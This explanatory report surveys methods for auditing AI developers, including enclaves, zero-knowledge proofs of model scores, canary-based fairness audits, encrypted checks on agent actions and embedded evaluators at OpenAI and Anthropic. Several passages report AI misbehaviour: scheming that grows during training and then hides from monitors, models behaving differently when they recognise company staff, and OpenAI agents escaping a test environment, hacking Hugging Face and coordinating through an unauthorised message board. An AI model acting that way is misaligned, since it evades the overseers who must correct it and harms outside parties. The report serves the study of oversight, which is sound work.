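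Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in the hardware. In a side-channel attack, the host infers secrets from signals such as timing or patterns of memory use, without breaking the encryption. In other attacks, the host interferes with the machine while it runs, or gives the chip false information about where data is in memory. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their security claims. The AViD summary adds that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and suggests sealed enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Security also depends on how well chip makers protect their signing keys, because someone with a stolen key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave.

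Software mistakes are probably the more common danger. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents at companies that run AI models in enclaves for paying customers. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker got in through flaws in the enclave's software. Volunteers reviewing that software had noticed an unprotected entry point months earlier, but missed the flaws that let the attacker use it. Apart from one review in 2025, professional auditors had never examined this kind of software.

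The choice of host determines who suffers most from a failure. Google kept Gemini's weights on its own cloud, so a broken enclave would have exposed AVERI's questions but added little risk to the weights. That made the pilot easy for Google to accept. If a neutral company had hosted the enclave, the questions would have been safer from Google, but a flaw could have given outsiders a copy of the model. Developers will probably insist on hosting their most dangerous models themselves, because they can't recall stolen weights, whereas an auditor can write new questions after a leak.

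## Can facts about a hidden model be proved?

An audit run in an enclave is only as secure as the enclave's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, needs no special hardware. The developer runs the test on its own computers and sends the auditor the result with a file the auditor can use to check it. Researchers can now produce such proofs for a language model with 400 billion weights, and the computation required has fallen far enough that an auditor could reasonably ask for them.

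### Proving one score

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 94% of an auditor's questions correctly. The audit would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment C = H(r, W), where W stands for the weights, r is a random number and H is a hash function. C reveals nothing about W, and the developer cannot find different weights that produce the same C. (Message franking uses the same trick, since Alice's tag fixes her message without revealing it.)
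2. The auditor sends the questions and a marking program.
3. The developer runs the model and gets 94%.
4. It then creates a proof that it knows an r and a W for which H(r, W) = C, and that a model with weights W scores 94% on these questions.
5. The auditor checks the proof using only C, the questions and the score.

A developer that ran a better model for the test could not complete step 4, because the better model's weights would not match C.

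The toy model from earlier shows how an auditor can check a calculation on hidden numbers. Its score for "train" was 2a − b, so the hidden weights are 2 and −1. The auditor sets a = 3 and b = 1, and the developer reports a score of 5. To prove that score, the developer picks a random mask for each weight, say 40 and 17, and commits to both masks. It uses the masks in place of the weights on the auditor's input and sends the result, 40×3 + 17×1 = 137. The auditor replies with a random number, say 6. The developer multiplies its weights by 6, adds the masks and sends 52 and 11. The auditor applies these to the same input and gets 52×3 + 11×1 = 167, which equals 137 + 6×5.

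If the developer had claimed a score of 7, the auditor would have expected 179. The developer could have prepared for this by sending 125 instead of 137, but only if it had guessed the 6. Real systems choose from so many numbers that guessing is hopeless. They also use commitments that can be added together, so the auditor can confirm that 52 and 11 came from the committed weights and masks. The two numbers reveal nothing new, because any weights that give a score of 5 could have produced them. (For this to be strictly true, the arithmetic has to keep only remainders after division by a large prime.)

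A language model repeats such multiplications billions of times and also uses functions that are not sums or products. For those functions, the developer typically proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table. The developer can also replace the auditor's random number with a hash of everything the developer has sent so far. The developer can then create the proof without the auditor's participation, and anyone can check it later.

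### Audits of data and training

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to almost any question about a model and its training data. With its system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to the data and the finished weights, and proves step by step that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit program F(data, weights). The developer runs F and publishes the output with a proof.

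The proof hides everything except the output, so the output can still leak confidential information. For example, a program that prints the training data is a valid F, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a developer to refuse it.

They estimated the cost of several audits at cloud computing prices:

| Audit question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank a film lower than it should? (accurate to 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
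| The same question, accurate to 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training photos closely resemble a copyright holder's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations differ if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The models were small, and the image classifiers had at most a few million weights. ZKAudit reveals a model's architecture but not its weights.

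No one seems to have produced such a proof for the full training of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training with a 512-token challenge, for models with up to 13 billion weights. The proof took 131 seconds for the largest model, and committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion weights. But the tests used synthetic inputs, and a challenge that short cannot show what happened over months of training. An auditor who wants to know how a developer trained a large model still has to read the training records.

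### What it costs to prove an answer

Proofs that a model gave a particular answer have improved much faster. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework that lets a company run such proofs as a routine part of an audit. In its example, a bank must show that its approved model produced its credit scores. On a desktop computer, a proof took under a second for a credit model with 7,800 weights and about 8 seconds for image models with up to 3.5 million. For the smallest models, the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model.

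Systems designed for language models do much better. In 2024 zkLLM handled models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues hid the weights of models the size of GPT-2. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg describes two newer systems, his own and FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same year.

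| System | Model | Time to create a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without an AI chip | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all. He therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve is the better guide to how long an audit of a closed model would take. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text.

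By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a passage of text, which is enough for the answer to a multiple-choice question. At the reported speed, a test with 1,000 such questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take one chip less than three hours. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a test this size on a model this size. But Anthropic demonstrated the system on a model that anyone can download, and proofs for the largest closed models would probably take more computing.

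### A proof about a copy

These proofs are limited because they work with whole numbers, whereas companies run their models with rounded decimals. The rounding depends on the chip and the order in which it adds numbers. The developer therefore makes a whole-number copy of the model and proves what the copy does.

The copy behaves much like the original model but not identically. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions. FlashProve's copy chose the same token as its original at 91% to 93% of positions. On multiple-choice and arithmetic tests, Sable's copies of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals. Such copies may be good enough for measuring average scores, but one different token can change the rest of a long answer. An auditor looking for a rare fault can't assume the copy shares it.

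The developer could avoid the problem by serving the copy to its customers. Solberg wrote software for this. It produced text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version of the same model when answering 32 requests at once.

Song proposes checking the original model instead. The developer commits to the numbers its model computed, and the proof tests randomly chosen parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding errors. This checks the model that customers use, but with the default settings, a dishonest developer could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Reducing that to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315. Song's system took 450 seconds to prove a result for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, so it is at a much earlier stage than FlashProve.

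*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster spot check. The developer commits to all of a model's activations in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals a randomly chosen path through the network. Someone can check the path in 12 milliseconds, but they have to see the activations and weights along it, so repeated checks would gradually reveal the model.

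### Which model, and which questions?

A proof, like a certificate from an enclave, doesn't show which model customers get. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

One remedy is to let customers request proofs too. If an insurer's model rejects a claim, the customer could demand a proof that the decision came from the model with commitment C. Since a proof takes many times as much computing as the answer, the insurer might provide one only for disputed or randomly selected claims. Alternatively, the servers could attest to the model they are running, but that again requires trusting the hardware.

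Cryptography also cannot show whether the test was a good one. A proof of a 94% score is valid even if the questions were too easy. In the copyright audit, a program compares numerical descriptions of pictures, and somebody has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as a copy. ZKAudit shows that the developer used the data it committed to, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that it does not protect against manipulated training data.

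A sensible test can mislead if its result doesn't hold for new cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to developers whose models pass the audit but behave differently in use.

Their remedy is test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The developer has to commit to its model first, and the auditor then has to draw questions at random from the kind of cases the model will be used on. Ordinary statistics then apply, so if the model gets 940 out of 1,000 fresh questions right, the auditor can be about 95% confident that its true accuracy is within 1.5 percentage points of 94%. Without independence, the proof shows only how the model did on those 1,000 questions.

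The developer sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones next time. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set or reuses one that the developer has largely seen. Replacing the questions is a continuing expense, especially where an expert has to write the correct answers. An enclave that hides the questions from the developer would let the auditor use them for longer.

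Even with fresh questions, the auditor learns only about cases like the ones in the sample. Such questions would not expose the hidden signature trigger in the earlier loan model, for example.

### Hiding which answers will count

Godinot and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation and needs no proof about the model's calculations. It is meant for cases where a developer changes its answers when it knows an auditor is asking. They cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

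A developer can cheat on a fairness test by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor tests a loan model on 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, and fails the developer if the approval rates differ by more than an agreed tolerance. If the difference is one percentage point over the tolerance, the developer can pass by changing two answers, since each change moves one group's rate by half a point.

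The auditor's defence is to include some questions to which it already knows the model's real answer, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the developer changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With n = 400, m = 2, k = 50 and q = 1, this gives 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Even with 50 perfectly disguised canaries, the developer would go undetected about 78% of the time.

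Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder by hiding which answers the auditor will use:

1. The two sides agree on a large pool of questions, say 2,000, with 1,000 people from each group.
2. The developer answers all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, which prevents the developer from learning which ones they are.
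4. The auditor compares the approval rates and checks the canaries.

The developer can no longer adjust just the 400 answers that matter. It has to reduce the gap across the whole pool, and by more than before, because a random sample might happen to show a larger gap than the pool does. According to the paper's theorem, the developer has at least a 1 − δ chance of passing if it changes

m = (g + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

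answers. Here g is the part of the gap above the tolerance, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the pool. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is about 0.209, so m = (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 after rounding up. That is 11% of the pool, and 50 canaries would detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.89^50, or 99.7%.

This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The theorem gives a number of changes that is certain to be enough, but a developer might need fewer. If both approval rates are near one half, the usual formula for sampling error suggests that about 84 changes would give the same 95% chance of passing. A developer willing to accept a 50% chance would need only 10.

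| Developer's plan | Answers changed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a known set of 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 22% |
| Adjust the pool and pass about half the time | 10 (0.5%) | 22% |
| Adjust the pool and pass 95% of the time, estimated from sampling error | 84 (4.2%) | 88% |
| Adjust the pool and pass 95% of the time, guaranteed by the theorem | 220 (11%) | 99.7% |

A larger pool therefore doesn't help much by itself, because the developer has to change the same share of it. The auditor gains because a developer that doesn't know the sample needs a safety margin. The margin of 0.209 is possible only if the regulator tolerates a gap of more than 21 percentage points, which would be very lenient. With a stricter limit, the developer can at most remove the gap.

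This happened in the paper's experiments on real data, where a simulated developer tried to hide half of its unfairness. The margin required by the theorem's formula was larger than the tolerance in all seven settings, so the developer removed the whole gap instead of half, which made detection more likely. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial bias in predictions of reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for gender bias in predictions of credit card default. In a test on hate speech, it stayed low, rising from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was under one percentage point and one group made up 8% of the pool.

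The retrieval itself takes little time or storage. Fetching one answer from a small database took about a millisecond, and 2,000 yes-or-no answers fit in 250 bytes. Retrieval also requires no changes to the model, unlike a proof that needs a whole-number copy of the model.

In this audit, encryption hides the auditor's choice of answer from the developer's server, which can read every answer in its database. The auditor holds the key, as Bob did when he fetched a digit without revealing which one he wanted. This is probably the closest that auditing comes to encrypted search, although end-to-end encryption in messaging hides the stored messages themselves from the server.

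Unlike a proof about a committed model, canaries can also reveal whether the public service gives different answers from the audited ones. The method works best for models that give short, fixed answers, because a chatbot may word its reply differently each time, which would make a changed answer harder to recognise. The developer also knows the pool, and could treat everyone in it fairly while continuing to discriminate against other people. The only protections against this are the canaries and a pool that resembles the real customers.

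### Checking an agent's actions under encryption

An AI agent is a model that acts for a user, for example by sending emails or changing files. Many businesses might want a specialist firm to check each action before it happens, but the firm would ordinarily need to see the user's instructions and data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption to avoid this. Its example is an office agent that may read internal prices but may send customers only the public version of a quotation.

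The SealCall system has trusted software on the user's side that turns the instructions, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of 256 numbers. The software encrypts the list and sends it to the auditing firm. The firm's server compares the list with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. The user's software decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest score is above a set threshold.

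The encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, about 9,000 times as long as the unencrypted one. With preparation, a full check averaged 0.66 seconds, not counting network time. That is a small delay for an agent that already waits several seconds for a model to respond.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. SealCall achieved an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1 on 1,252 recorded actions. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SealCall also blocked 11% of the safe actions. Encryption did not cause these errors, because the encrypted and unencrypted versions made the same decision in every test. A simpler statistical method scored 0.91 on the same data, and its encrypted version was faster in a separate timing test.

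SealCall also did badly when only the user's permission changed. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the same action was safe under one set of circumstances and unsafe under another, and they worded each case in two ways. SealCall did not classify all four versions correctly in any scenario. An office agent could therefore send a customer the wrong quotation without SealCall detecting it.

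Like most schemes for searching encrypted data, SealCall relies on an honest server and gives the result only to the key-holder. This suits a business that wants protection without revealing its secrets, but a regulator could not use it to find out how often a developer's agents misbehave.

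## What changes when the auditor works inside the company?

A regulator that can't search a developer's encrypted records can send someone to the place where the developer reads them. The equivalent in messaging is client-side scanning, in which software on Alice's phone could check the message "the invoice is late" before the phone encrypts it. This leaves the encryption intact, but opponents say it defeats the purpose of encrypting messages.

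### Scanning photos on the phone

The best-known system of this kind is Apple's abandoned plan, mentioned earlier, to check photos for known abuse images on their way to its cloud. Its design hides the results from Apple until an account has about 30 matches:

1. The phone computes a hash of the photo, using a method that gives the same result if someone resizes or recompresses the picture.
2. It combines this hash with a disguised list of hashes of known abuse images, and attaches an encrypted record to the photo. Neither the phone nor its owner can tell whether the photo matched.
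3. If it did match, Apple's server can open the outer layer of the record, where it finds one piece of a key. Otherwise the server gets nothing it can use.
4. Once an account has produced enough pieces, Apple can assemble the key and see small copies of the matching photos. An employee checks them before Apple reports the user.

The pieces work like points on a line. Suppose Apple needed only two matches, and the phone generated the secret line y = 5 + 3x, where 5 is the key. One matching photo gives Apple the point (1, 8), but a line through that point could have any key. A second match gives it (4, 17). Only one line passes through both points, and its value at x = 0 is the key, 5. Apple's real system used a curve that takes about 30 points to determine.

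Within two weeks of the announcement in August 2021, a programmer had extracted the hash software from iPhones already in use, and other people had made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple replied that the final version would be different and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

The fullest case against the idea is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by 14 security experts, most of whom had also written *Keys under doormats*. They had several objections:

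- A wiretap targets a suspect, but a scanner examines everybody's content without any suspicion.
- Users can't check what the scanner is looking for, because the list is secret. A government could press the company to add political images.
- Only a policy limits the scan to photos on their way to the cloud. Similar software could check everything on the phone.
- Criminals have the scanner too. They can alter a picture until it no longer matches, or send innocent people harmless pictures that do.
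- The scanner gives hackers something new to attack, as well as abusive partners who can get hold of the phone.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for abuse material. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted services, which in practice would have had to scan messages on users' devices. The European Parliament's 2023 position exempted encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their version but kept voluntary scanning. Neither version would force an encrypted service to scan its users' phones, though critics worry that a general duty to reduce risks could push companies to do so. Parliament and the member states had not agreed on a final law when the temporary exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026.

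### Do the objections apply to a company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside auditor who works inside the developer's company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Like the scanner on Alice's phone, the evaluator works where the secrets are readable, on equipment owned by the party being inspected.

The objection about mass surveillance is much weaker here, because an evaluator examines one company and not billions of people whom nobody suspects. But the company's employees and users still have privacy to lose. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that internal chat channels can mix safety discussions with personal information. (Charnock also led the earlier paper that defined three levels of access.)

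When the evaluator works inside the company, the search is more likely to become too narrow than too broad, because the developer negotiates the evaluator's contract. Alice would have had no say in what Apple's list contained, so the worry there was that the search would expand.

A company could probably evade an audit more easily than a criminal could have evaded Apple's hash software. The criminal would have had to experiment with the software, but a developer knows who the evaluators are, when they are coming and which files they want. It could select the documents and coach its staff before a scheduled visit. Food hygiene and nuclear inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced. But an AI developer may need notice to vet evaluators and prepare their laptops, so Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist surprise visits.

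Giving an auditor access on site creates a new way to steal secrets, but it may be safer than giving remote access. A remote auditor needs login details that work over the internet, and a thief who steals them might reach the model's weights. On site, the developer can provide the laptop, lock the room and check what leaves the building. Lawyers in American patent cases already inspect rival companies' source code in a similar way, reading it on the owner's secured computers and taking no copies.

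### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei proposed using embedded evaluators to verify a slowdown. Amodei promised them desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

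Evaluators had been asking for this partly because they usually tested a model only once it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late for some of the worst risks. A model can do damage inside the company months before the public gets it, and the damage may depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

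Evaluators can also miss a fault that is no longer visible by the end of training. Charnock and colleagues describe how scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then become hidden because the model stops writing down the reasoning that revealed it. An evaluator could see this change in copies of the model saved at different stages, but not in the final version alone, even with access to its weights, unless some trace of the earlier behaviour remained.

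Working on site also makes it easier to ask follow-up questions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its internal safeguards. METR said one flaw the tests exposed was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

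### Seven things to agree on

The developer and the evaluators have a lot to settle before the evaluators start work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues divide it into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. Their recommendations go considerably further than the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and its pilot concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

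| Question | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the limits on what those agents can do | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work | From a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
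| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What are the terms? | The developer grants further requests unless it has a specific reason not to, which it must share | OpenAI decides on further requests, and Transluce reports publicly what it refused |
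| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter | A final report that leaves out models used only inside OpenAI |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body | To OpenAI's executives, then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Permanent inspectors are normal in some industries. American nuclear plants each have at least two, and slaughterhouses can't legally operate without a federal inspector present. Permanent inspectors would suit AI companies too, because audit findings there go out of date quickly. But few organisations can do this work, and evaluators who work permanently inside one company can't test other companies' models.

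Letting the developer decide when to invite evaluators also creates a selection problem. A company may be more willing to invite them when it expects a good result, so the published reports could together give too favourable a picture even if each one is accurate.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Transluce, Apollo, METR and Goodfire.

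Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is the largest embedded evaluation whose staffing is public. Six people will work inside the company for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three questions.

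METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries tasks and gets a score for each attempt. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess the company's monitoring systems.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting how models work internally, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This is a rare case of outsiders getting white-box access to a leading closed model. However, OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for the findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

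Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them without being forced to, but he argued that the pilots fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, saying its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

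### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

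OpenAI disputes this. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI promised in its announcement to give Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and training data for the first stage of its work, which could mean one part of one model's training. But OpenAI also listed four claims for Apollo to assess, including that models had not tried to undermine control during internal use. Records from one part of training can't show whether that is true. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, reached the same conclusion in a memo, according to Faisal. Apollo will have to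 draw more limited conclusions unless the talks get it more access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended organising each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute. The dispute shows a practical advantage of this approach, which is that outsiders can compare the claims with the evaluators' access and see which claims the evaluators cannot check. The phrase "employee-like access" doesn't allow that comparison on its own because it could mean almost anything.

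### Permission to publish

An embedded evaluator who has seen everything may still be unable to tell the public about it, because the evaluator agrees in advance to let the developer check the report. Encryption has no real equivalent of this barrier, since Bob can show Alice's message to anyone once he has decrypted it.

Before these arrangements, developers often published outsiders' findings themselves. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said it reported such findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents released with its models. METR wrote its own public *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but needed each company's approval to disclose non-public information. Charnock and colleagues add that METR removed some supporting context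 without marking every gap.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

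These fears are reasonable, but the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a model learned to cheat because of one unusual training method, the evaluator can't fully explain the problem without describing the method. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

The developers also worry about legal exposure, because a court can demand an evaluator's records, much as an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore create evidence against itself, which a competitor can avoid by refusing.

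OpenAI's agreements handle these problems in different ways:

- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
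- Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The restriction on Transluce could keep the most important results from the public. Models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. If Transluce finds a similar danger in an unreleased model, the committee will learn of it, but the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

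Another drawback is that the rule about employees limits what the evaluator can publish. If an employee privately says that a safety test was badly run, the evaluator can look into the claim but can't publish it. The rule might protect the company from gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that embedding an evaluator is supposed to provide.

### What withheld examples changed

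A published verdict can be useful even when some of the evidence stays secret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the deeper access that Amodei later promised.

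Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put much less weight on its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which changed their reasons for the verdict but not the verdict itself. An outsider with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and might have expected it to protect against more capable models too.

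Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

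A developer with power over publication can evidently let serious criticism through, but these two cases can't show how often that happens, because the public might never hear of a review that a developer vetoed.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed example of embedded work so far. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and spent several days hacking the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models. The agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

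*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had seven agreed questions to answer. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to further visits, and it provided a fuller set of transcripts when the researchers asked. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

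Their access was still narrow. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. They had so many transcripts that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Three people working for six days provide at most 18 working days, whereas Apollo's six evaluators would provide roughly 500 in four months if they all worked full time.

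The scope also determined which parts of the story came from outsiders. Wijk and colleagues say they covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues' 91-page report concentrates on the agents' behaviour. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's 37-page account for the full sequence of events, including the days after the attack. The outside investigation therefore provides much better evidence about what the agents did than about how OpenAI handled it.

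OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Some internet companies similarly publish regular statements that they have received no secret court orders, so that users will notice if the statements stop. In both cases, the public learns whether something important is being withheld, but not what it is.

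### Can an insider stay independent?

The experts Krywko quotes worry that embedded evaluators will become too friendly with the people they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In his essay, Amodei rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what companies redact.

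The usual remedies have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues suggest replacing evaluators from time to time, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining the developer or a rival makes recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people. Having colleagues who never work at the company review the findings seems less burdensome, as long as those reviewers can see the unredacted evidence.

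Apollo's complaint is some evidence against capture, since its head of research openly criticised OpenAI, but the pilot had barely begun and friendships take longer to form. OpenAI's power over access is a more immediate threat to independence, because an evaluator who criticises the company may later need its approval for another request. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, though Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

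Embedding an auditor could also change how the models behave. Krywko reports a Transluce experiment in which models answered slightly more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee. A model might also take an evaluator on a company laptop for an employee. The evaluator can disguise a test as ordinary use, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows whether they have recognised the person, so it is difficult to know if the disguise worked.

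Deeper access seems worth some loss of independence when the evidence exists only inside the company, such as training records and the behaviour of internal agents. The loss is easier to accept if evaluators can publish what they asked for, what the developer refused and which conclusions were weaker as a result. Evaluators don't need to make the same compromise to study a released model's ordinary behaviour, because outsiders can answer many questions about it without the company's permission.

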